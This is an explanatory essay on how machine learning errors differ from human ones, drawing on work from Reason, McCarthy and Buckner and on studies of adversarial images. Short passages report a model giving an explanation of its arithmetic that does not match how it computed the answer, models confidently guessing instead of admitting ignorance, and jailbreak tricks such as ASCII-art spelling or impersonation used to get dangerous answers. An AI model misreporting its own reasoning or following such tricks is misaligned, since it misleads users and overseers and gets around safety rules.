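# How machine errors differ from human errors, and why strange ones are judged more harshly

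## What counts as an error, and two ways to compare people with machines

Machine learning systems are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best known are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. On many tasks, machine learning systems now make fewer mistakes than people do. Some of the mistakes they still make look unlike any a person would make, and many writers hold that people forgive these less readily than equally frequent human mistakes. The claim about the errors could be true without the claim about how people judge them, and vice versa.

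Suppose two respondents are asked which month comes six months after August. The answer is February, but one says January and the other says Tuesday. An examiner would take off the same point for each, yet most of us would think worse of the respondent who said Tuesday. It isn't obvious why, since Tuesday does no more damage than January and probably does less. A patient who writes January in the diary will turn up a month early for a February appointment, but nobody would act on an answer that isn't a month.

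The difference seems to be what a listener can infer about the respondent's other answers. The obvious explanation for "January" is that the respondent counted August as month one and so stopped a month short. Someone who does that knows what months are and what order they come in, and will probably get the next question right or nearly right. Because "Tuesday" has no obvious explanation, the listener has no idea what else might go wrong. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) raise this worry about business advice. They argue that it is not enough for a language model to understand what makes a product profitable if it might also "forget what money is".

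### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists have worked out many of these histories for human errors. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, sorts errors by intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. If a person did not mean to act, the movement was involuntary and Reason does not count it as an error. If the person meant to act but the action did not go as planned, the error was a slip (the execution failed) or a lapse (memory failed). If the action went as planned but the plan was inadequate, the error was a mistake. Mistakes are rule-based when someone misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or neglects a good one, and knowledge-based when the situation is new and the person has no rule for it.

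In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjustment has made a knowledge-based one.

The labels matter because each kind of error has a different cause, and so a different remedy. Slips happen during routine work in familiar surroundings, when a person is worried or distracted. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips occur when a strong habit intrudes. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales, who normally drove his route in a single-decker, took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, shearing off the top deck and killing six people. More instruction about bridges would hardly have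 helped him, though more instruction might well help the junior doctor. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason writes that mistakes are also harder to notice than slips, because it is not always clear what the ideal plan would have been.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, looked more closely at slips alone in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). He defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and he sets aside faulty goals and faulty decisions. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He explains slips with *schemas*, organised pieces of know-how that mostly run by themselves once triggered. For example, the road from Norman's university to the fish store is nearly the same as the road home. To buy fish, he has to set up a special schema that triggers at one particular turning. If it is not active enough when he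 reaches the turning, the better-learned route takes over and he arrives home without any fish.

Some slips look very odd. Norman repeats William James's example of an absent-minded person who goes upstairs to dress for dinner, takes off one garment after another and gets into bed. Reason reprints a story from the *Spectator* of 1711 about a man who had picked up a curious pebble to give to a friend, took out his watch to tell the time, threw the watch into the Thames and put the pebble in his pocket. This seems strange to a bystander until he learns that the man, with the watch in his hand and the pebble on his mind, had swapped the objects of two actions.

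Reason thinks one principle covers nearly all such cases. When inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge leaves part of a mental process underspecified, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. For example, if people answer a run of questions with oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and are then asked what the white of an egg is called, the vast majority will say "yolk". On Reason's account, then, human errors recur in patterns rather than at random, and the same situations mislead different people in the same way.

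### How a trained system comes to an answer

A language model develops its procedures for answering questions during training, without anyone writing them. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, this favours any internal procedure that predicts well, whether or not a person would use it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such procedure in Claude, its own model. To add 36 and 59, Claude runs two computations in parallel, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

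The small open model Llama 3.1 8B solves the question about August in an even less familiar way. According to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, without stepping through the months. It holds 14 as a set of positions on circles rather than as a point on a line. The circles correspond to the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on, and the model adds on each one separately. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that account, traces the sums to 28 artificial neurons that the model re-uses across its tasks. A person who counts on fingers can easily stop one month short, but if the model's sum went wrong on one circle, there is no particular reason to expect its answer to be a month next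 to February.

A machine can also make a familiar-looking error by following a different procedure from a person's. People add columns from right to left. Language models write their answers from left to right, so they have to commit to the leading digit before they reach the columns that might change it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that they rely on looking one digit ahead and miss a carry that arises further along. For example, 347 + 256 is 603. The hundreds add to 5 and the tens to 9, with no sign of a carry, so a system that looks no further than the tens writes 5 first and may end with 503. A person can also get 503 by forgetting the last carry. But people forget carries on all sorts of sums, whereas a system with this limitation should do well on most sums and fail where a carry has to pass through a 9. A hundred sums would probably be enough to distinguish the two, though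 a single wrong answer would not.

Made-up answers are even harder to place in Reason's scheme. Anthropic found that Claude declines questions by default, and that a signal for familiar names switches this default off. Sometimes the signal fires for a familiar name that Claude has no facts about, and Claude invents an answer. Reason's scheme sorts errors into slips, lapses and mistakes by starting from what the agent meant to do, and it is unclear what would count as the intention here. An explanation at a different level sounds much more human. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess, like students in a hard exam, because the usual training and grading reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

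The vocabulary of human error can still be useful for machines. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt it for investigating why an AI agent (a system that acts through tools such as a browser) caused harm. They classify failures by whether they occurred in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. They add that these labels describe flaws in behaviour and imply no human-like mental state, so an investigator who uses them still has to establish the cause separately.

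### Error rate, error pattern and severity

Suppose a test has 100 items, 20 hard for most people and 80 easy. Two test-takers each get 10 items wrong.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the 20 hard items | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong on the 80 easy items | 0 | 10 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |

The *error rate* is the share of attempts that go wrong, and here it is the same for both sources. The *error pattern* is which items go wrong and what wrong answers the source gives, and here the two sources have no wrong item in common. Researchers measure such overlap as error consistency, which is how far two decision makers are right and wrong on the same items beyond what their accuracies predict by chance. Anyone who relies on source A knows to check the hard items, but relying on source B means checking the easy ones too, which people don't usually bother to do. However, B is very useful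 for checking A. If both do the whole test, they disagree on exactly 20 items, which reveals all 20 errors, while a second copy of A would reveal none of A's errors.

A single accuracy score hides all this, as *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) points out. Some users already consider the pattern of errors when choosing which system to buy or run. *LR-Robot* (2026), which used language models to classify 417 research papers, compared five models and preferred those whose errors fell on papers that every model got wrong over those that also failed on otherwise easy papers. The same preference would favor A in the table.

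People and machines can be alike in which items they get wrong but not in the wrong answers they give, or the reverse. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and vision models recognise distorted images. It uses one measure for whether two viewers fail on the same images and another for whether they give the same wrong label when both fail. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. People and language models tended to fail on different puzzles, but their wrong answers often had the same sort of fault, such as a rule that was too simple or that fitted only some of the examples.

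A *human-like error*, such as January, is one that a reasonable share of people would make on the same item. A person can also make an error that isn't human-like: a man threw the watch into the Thames, but too few people would do the same for it to qualify.

*Severity* is the harm an error does, and it is separate from the error rate. If each of A's ten errors costs 10 pounds, A's errors cost 100 pounds in all; if nine of B's cost nothing and the tenth costs 1,000, B's errors cost ten times as much at the same error rate. The figures could just as easily be reversed. Reason insists that an error's outcome depends largely on circumstances, not on the psychology behind it. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but a slip of the same kind at the controls of a nuclear power plant helped to cause the Chernobyl disaster. He complains that managers, journalists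 and lawyers tend to assume a monumental blunder behind every terrible result. Strangeness and harm are also poor guides to each other. Schneier and Sanders say explicitly that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness", not in their frequency or severity.

### The same-error and equal-rate comparisons

Whether people judge machines more harshly depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In a *same-error comparison*, the researcher attributes an identical mistake to a person or to a machine and compares the judgements. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives an everyday example. A driver leaves the usual route to avoid traffic, guesses wrong and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would dismiss the mistake, but many would hesitate to trust a satellite navigation device again if it had made the same one. In an *equal-rate comparison*, the researcher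 compares how people judge two sources that err equally often but in different ways, like A and B in the table.

The two comparisons can give opposite answers about the same observers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers take 2 points of trust off a person for an ordinary error but only 1 off a machine, and 5 off either for a strange error. On the same-error comparison, observers are more lenient towards the machine when the error is ordinary. Now suppose the person and the machine make ten errors each, and all of the person's are ordinary but six of the machine's are strange. The person loses 20 points, while the machine loses 4 for its ordinary errors and 30 for its strange ones, so observers are harsher towards the machine on the equal-rate comparison. If they instead took 3 points off the machine for each ordinary error, but dismissed its strange ones as glitches and took nothing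 off, it would lose only 12 points. Observers would then be harsher towards the machine for an ordinary error but more lenient towards it at equal error rates.

A gap on the same-error comparison may be reasonable, because an identical mistake can be different evidence about different sources. As a commentary on om.co (2026) notes about AI-written software, a person's mistake usually stays local, whereas a model that has learned something wrong can repeat it in every codebase it touches. That would be a reason to react more strongly to the machine's mistake. A gap on the equal-rate comparison may be unjustified, even though the mistakes differ. Disliking source B makes sense only if its pattern of errors does more harm or makes harm harder to prevent, and its errors may just be unpleasant to look at.

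### The jagged frontier and algorithm aversion

Source B, which gets every hard item right and some easy ones wrong, is an extreme case of a *jagged frontier*, AI researchers' term for an uneven boundary of ability, where a system does hard tasks well and fails some that people find easy. The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on professional work. In that paper, the term has a slightly narrower meaning. It describes how using AI improves people's performance on some tasks and worsens it on others, even when the tasks belong to the same piece of work and seem about equally difficult.

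*Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to prefer a human adviser to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after they see the algorithm err. Dietvorst and colleagues named it, and in their five experiments the algorithm, a statistical forecasting model, outperformed the people. Ordinary forecasting errors are enough to cause this aversion, even when nothing about them is strange.

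Schneier and Sanders hold that machine errors differ in kind from human ones and call for more caution and new safeguards. Others reply that the difference is overstated, and can cite LeGris and colleagues, who found shared faults in the wrong answers of people and models. Dietvorst and colleagues object to the harsher reaction to machine errors because it sends people back to human forecasters who do worse than the algorithm. Some doubt that this reaction is general, since people may be quite willing to trust an algorithm before they have watched it fail.

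## The case that machine errors are a different kind and deserve more caution

Schneier and Sanders begin with what we know from everyday life about human mistakes. People mostly make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Most of us would make mistakes in calculus, but few would forget what a number is. Mistakes also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People make more mistakes when tired or distracted. They also often know when a question is beyond their knowledge, and will answer "I don't know" to a question about calculus.

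On this account, language models' errors occur at seemingly random times and are spread fairly evenly over everything the models have learned. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It does not tire as people do, so users cannot watch for times when it is more prone to error. It is also equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

Machine errors can get past checks designed around human weaknesses, and people usually rely on such checks because checking every answer from scratch takes too much work. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes after too long at one task, but a program doesn't get tired, so rotation wouldn't reduce its errors. Surgical teams count their instruments because people forget things, but the count doesn't catch other kinds of error. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction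 in two accounts, and the totals have to agree. A clerk who writes 540 instead of 450 in one account will probably write the correct figure in the other, so the totals will differ and reveal the mistake. Software that reads the invoice once and fills in both accounts will copy any misreading into both, so the totals will agree despite the error.

Appeals depend on the reasons a judge gives. A higher court looks for a faulty step in those reasons, which works only if they led to the decision. Schneier and Sanders warn that language models can produce plausible explanations that have nothing to do with how they got an answer, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1.

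The same goes for informal checking. An editor reading a good historian's manuscript checks the dates and quotations but assumes the historian knows that kings can't issue orders after they die. If errors could appear anywhere, the editor would have to check every sentence, which might take longer than writing the book.

Engineers in dangerous industries also prefer failures they can foresee, because they can prepare a safe mode for them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture, and concluded that predictable failures are better than rare, surprising ones, even if the predictable ones happen more often. The paper adds that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable if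 it works alone.

### McCarthy and MYCIN

The argument long predates language models. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy made it about expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge, usually as a long list of rules. His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Physicians entered the patient's symptoms and test results, and the program applied its rules to recommend antibiotics. When physicians used it as its designers intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

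McCarthy nevertheless called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limitations. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that.

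A doctor could make that mistake only by forgetting that patients can die, but MYCIN had no concept of death. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. As McCarthy explains, it did not predict what a treatment would do. The programs of the time also could not easily represent two processes running at once, such as an antibiotic killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid. For most infections in its field, this made no difference because users needed only the right antibiotic from it. MYCIN and an expert would therefore get similar scores on a test made up of such cases, and the test would not reveal that MYCIN had no concept of a patient dying.

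McCarthy still thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits, since a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. When a questioner asked whether the program itself needed common sense, he replied that this was "not clear". His 1983 notes, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, describe an even odder fault, in which MYCIN would accept amniotic fluid as a suspected site of infection in a male patient. He called this bug irrelevant in practice because the user presumably knows better.

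### What one strange error is evidence of

Both versions of the argument infer unseen errors from one observed error. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this inference precise. A person who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so an examiner can rule them all out with a few well-chosen questions.

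In the paper's notation, an interpretation *f* of a concept marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on all of them must be *f\**. A person who answers every keystone question correctly has therefore understood the concept. But a machine's interpretation may lie outside *F*ₕ, in which case it can agree with *f\** on the whole keystone and still be wrong about other examples. The paper's term for this is *potemkin understanding*, after the villages that were only façades.

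The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concept correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of requests to produce an example and 40 per cent of requests to edit one. They also misclassified roughly 28 per cent of given examples, where guessing would misclassify half. These models, GPT-4o among them, are now old, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the argument does not depend on the percentages. An error that no person would make is a sign that the machine's interpretation lies outside *F*ₕ, the set of ways people might interpret a concept, so passing an exam written for people no longer limits what else the machine may get wrong.

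A bizarre error is a stronger sign of a serious problem when sound systems rarely make such errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 job candidates have a serious gap in basic knowledge. Half of those 500 make a bizarre error in the interview, and so do 1 in 100 of the other 9,500. That is 250 candidates with a gap and 95 without one, so a candidate who makes a bizarre error has a 72 per cent chance of having a gap. Schneier and Sanders seem to have similar reasoning in mind when they write that incomprehensible mistakes by people are rare and often point to a more serious problem.

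If the candidates are machines instead, and 30 per cent of the sound ones also make a bizarre error, then 2,850 sound machines make one, compared with the same 250 that have a serious gap. The probability that a machine making such an error has a gap is then only 8 per cent, hardly more than the 5 per cent we started with. Serious gaps may well be much more common among machines than among job candidates, as a defender of the argument could answer, but that would be a reason for caution even before anyone saw a strange error.

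*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project in the mid-1990s in which researchers acted on this inference. They trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, the network gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another model, which learned readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern did exist in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

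The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to repair that fault, but nobody could read the networks to check for others. The networks might, for example, have treated pregnancy as protective too. The researchers therefore gave up the networks, their most accurate models, and used readable ones such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single number.

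Their suspicion was probably right. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's datasets. It treated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the other two groups, like patients with asthma, died less often because they got earlier and more aggressive care. The asthma rule was informative about other rules because any condition that brings a patient faster treatment can look protective in the records.

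A better test score could not have shown that the model was safe either. The asthmatic patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so the prediction that they would survive was correct there. It would have become dangerous only when hospitals used it to send such patients home. When the test resembles the work, we learn much less from a strange error. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of questions should score about 95 per cent on another sample from the same source. If a company has tried a system on 10,000 of its own invoices and found 50 errors, discovering that one of them is bizarre doesn't change the error rate of 0.5 per cent, though it may be a reason to look again at how much harm the errors could do.

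Even a real and general gap in a machine's knowledge may not matter if a person fills it. MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid in a man because it lacked general knowledge of who can be pregnant. McCarthy asked in his notes whether it needed to detect absurdities such as pregnant two-year-old boys, and answered "Probably not." The physician supplied the missing knowledge, but a version that prescribed without a physician would not have had that safeguard.

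### The essay's concessions and its two remedies

Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the strange behavior resembles human behavior. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer completely, but wording also sways people's answers in polls. Models tend to guess familiar place names such as "America" even when the question is about somewhere more exotic, which resembles the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of relying on whatever comes to mind first. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, perhaps as people do. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules would also work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is only a joke. Other tricks would not work on people, such as spelling out words as pictures made of typed symbols, which one group used to get a model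 to answer dangerous questions.

One of the two remedies they propose is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising a model more heavily for mistakes people find unintelligible. A model trained this way might answer January where it would once have answered Tuesday. If it had really begun to count in months as people do, its other errors would be easier to foresee. But if it had only learned which wrong answers look plausible, readers would catch fewer of its errors and be no better at guessing where the rest were.

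The other remedy is to build safeguards for the errors that machines make. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a person would find intolerable. Repetition helps when the errors vary from one attempt to the next. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examines errors that may often stay the same. It tests models on terms with a special local meaning, such as a common word that a glossary has redefined, without giving them the definition, which repeated asking cannot supply. The paper separately counts wrong answers that a model repeats identically in all ten samples and those that survive a majority vote.

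### How the claims have aged

The essay described the models of January 2025, and its claim that their errors fall at random, without clustering around topics, now looks wrong and was probably too strong then. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of other minds each one demands. These ratings could predict which individual questions each of 15 models would get right, even on new kinds of task, which would have been impossible if the errors were random.

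More recent models' failures cluster too. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 600 computer tasks and graded each task on several checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7 per cent of the checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check on 13.8 per cent of the tasks, but it did so on 28.7 per cent. The paper attributes this to all-or-nothing misunderstandings rather than isolated slips. Some of the clustering arises only because some tasks were harder than others. When the paper compared tasks of similar difficulty, Astra's failures still clustered together among the easy tasks but not among the rest.

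Machine errors sometimes cluster where a person would look for them, and sometimes don't. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly everything correctly, and their errors were concentrated in probability calculations and knowledge that is still changing, which is about where one would expect a doctor's errors. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models small enough to run locally, the hardest of 16 topics was counting, with an average accuracy of 27.64 per cent. Few people would think to check a model's counting. These results support a weaker claim, that machine errors have limits but experience with people doesn't teach us where those limits are, so someone has to find them by testing.

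The charge that machines are inconsistent has held up better. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the same tasks five times each. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Consistency remained low for all the models, and many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, although the latest models handled rewording somewhat better. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for preparing medical assessments. Several made no errors whenever they finished the job but failed entirely on another run, which would worry us more in a colleague than steady mediocrity would.

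Some models now admit ignorance, so "just as confident" is no longer a fair general description. The reasoning models in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) declined to answer more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. But when *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna legal questions with the correct option removed, the model still picked a wrong option 60 per cent of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91 per cent, much as MYCIN went on recommending tetracycline.

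## The case that the difference is overstated

Schneier and Sanders contrast machines with people, whom they describe as mostly making mistakes at the edge of what they know. Several philosophers and psychologists reply that this description is too generous to people, and that many experiments also exaggerate the difference by testing people under better conditions than machines. They accept that machines make odd errors, but think we can learn less about a machine from them than it seems.

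### The idealised human

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accuses critics of neural networks of *anthropofabulation*, his word for judging other minds by a human standard while exaggerating how well humans meet it. Animal researchers have made the same mistake. Some tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees separated from strangers by Plexiglas, so the setting could have caused what looked like a difference between species.

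Critics who say that a network needs millions of examples where a child needs one are undercounting the child's examples. They count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as a single example. Human vision takes in at least ten images a second, so the infant gets at least 6,000 views of the toy, and the brain can replay them many times during sleep. Buckner estimates that a fair count would be in the tens of thousands.

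He makes a similar point about explanations. In experiments on *choice blindness*, people choose between options, and the experimenter distracts them and then hands them one they didn't choose. Most explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. Schneier and Sanders's worry about a model's stated reasons therefore applies to a judge's reasons too. People also exploit badly designed scoring. In the game *Fallout 4*, for example, some players build and dismantle copper statues for twelve hours because each one earns a little experience, and nobody concludes that they have misunderstood the game.

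We can't call an error inhuman just because we can't imagine making it. Buckner's argument requires experimenters to give people the same items as machines, under the same conditions, and count the errors people actually make.

Psychologists have found many errors that few of us would imagine making. In the *Moses illusion*, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and most say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. In the *bat-and-ball problem*, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people, including students at selective universities, say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked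 people to count the passes in a basketball video, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

One absurd answer is weak evidence of ignorance. If a language model answered "two" to the question about Moses, a reader who had never heard of the illusion might well conclude that it didn't know the story. We don't conclude this about people, because we have plenty of other evidence that they know about Noah. Reason's account of human error also explains their answer, since Moses is a familiar figure from the same part of the Bible and fits the context well enough that people don't notice the mistake.

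However, these illusions are human-like errors, and anyone who writes quiz questions can plan for them. Schneier and Sanders worry about errors that nobody has planned for, and the Moses illusion doesn't show that people make as many of those as machines do.

### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when someone tests it. Babies know that things fall. When researchers show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare at it for longer, apparently surprised. So when babies drop their favourite toys, the cause is probably poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

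If a machine made a strange error only because of how the experimenter set up the test, we can infer little from it about the machine's other answers.

Firestone recommends three changes to experiments. Researchers can impose human limits on the machine, for instance by blurring its images as the eye does. They can impose the machine's limits on people, such as by making them choose from the same fixed list of labels. Or they can give people and machines different versions of the task, each suited to the one taking it, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

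He illustrates the last of these with an experiment on fragments of photographs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply if the piece is made slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same pieces declined gradually, and the researchers inferred that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But they had selected the pieces by testing people. When another team selected pieces by testing a network, its accuracy dropped just as sharply. Firestone considers the remaining difference, that people and networks rely on different pieces, less significant. He may be right for a theory of vision, but this is probably the difference that matters most to someone trying to predict a network's errors.

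Earlier researchers had found that people handled sentences with one clause nested inside another better than language models did. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". But the researchers had given the people substantial instructions, training and feedback, and had given the models none. As *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes, the psychologist Andrew Lampinen changed only the instructions, adding a few worked examples to the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

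Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the earlier mistake of blaming a failure on the ability under test when some side demand caused it. Even the way a question is asked can add a side demand. A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar.

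It isn't always obvious what counts as a side demand. Language models could match people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models of the time did badly. With enough ingenuity, one could excuse almost any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf require a side demand to worsen performance and to be conceptually independent of the ability in question, but people can still disagree about whether counting is independent of this sort of analogy.

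### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a machine learning system go wrong. To make one from a photograph, an attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the probabilities that a network assigns to its labels. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label, and repeats this until the network switches to it. A cap, written ε, limits how much each pixel's value can change on its scale of 256 levels. In a famous example reproduced by Buckner, a network labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, then a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change too small for people to see. Other adversarial images, called fooling images, look like static or abstract patterns, but a network confidently labels them as familiar objects.

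Few errors seem less human than these. But Firestone points out that some of the changes that cause them are too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary screen, so the person and the network haven't received the same picture.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, compared people and networks under more equal conditions. They added a simplified model of the retina to the input of ten networks and looked for image changes that fooled all ten, since a change that fools many systems is more likely to fool another. The changes were large enough to notice (ε = 32) but did not alter what the picture showed. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and pressed a button to choose a label, such as cat or dog.

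As a control, the researchers turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to its picture, which added just as much noise but hardly affected the networks. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks. They chose the answer that the alteration favoured more often than chance. With unlimited time, though, people generally weren't fooled, so the similarity may extend only to what people see at a glance.

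Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In one experiment, they showed 389 people two versions of the same picture, one altered towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. With ε at only 2, people chose the version altered towards the class named in the question 52 per cent of the time, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A network that had played no part in making the pictures chose the expected version 85.3 per cent of the time. People and networks are therefore sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but these patterns have little effect on people's choices and often determine a network's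 choices.

### Guessing the machine's answer

People who aren't fooled by a picture might still be able to tell how a machine would label it, which would be more useful to anyone supervising the machine. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with about 1,800 people. In the first, people saw 48 fooling images that a network had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each image, they were shown the network's label and one taken at random from the other images, and had to pick the network's. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

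In a harder version, people had to choose among all 48 labels, and 88 per cent of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the network's answers are less strange than they seem. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog but does not appear to be a real one. The network had to choose a label from its list and could not make that distinction.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much less agreement. The figure of 88 per cent is the share of people who did better than chance, however slightly. Someone guessing among 48 labels should match the network about once in 48 images, so two matches were enough to count as agreeing with it, and half of those with a single match were counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 per cent of blindfolded participants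 would have agreed with the network by this measure. On average, people matched the network's label on about 10 per cent of the images, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were agreeing with the network just by ruling out absurd alternatives. One image showed a fluorescent orange curve, which the network called a volcano. A person choosing between "volcano" and a random label such as "bagel" can get this right from the colour alone. The researchers took ten of the images and offered three other labels that fitted the visible features about as well. For the orange curve, these were lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent when the other labels were random. Chance was 25 per cent. The network had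 chosen from a thousand labels with more than 99 per cent confidence.

People can often see why a network answered "volcano" once they know that it did, but this doesn't help them predict the answer. That is a serious objection to the claim that people can foresee what a network will do.

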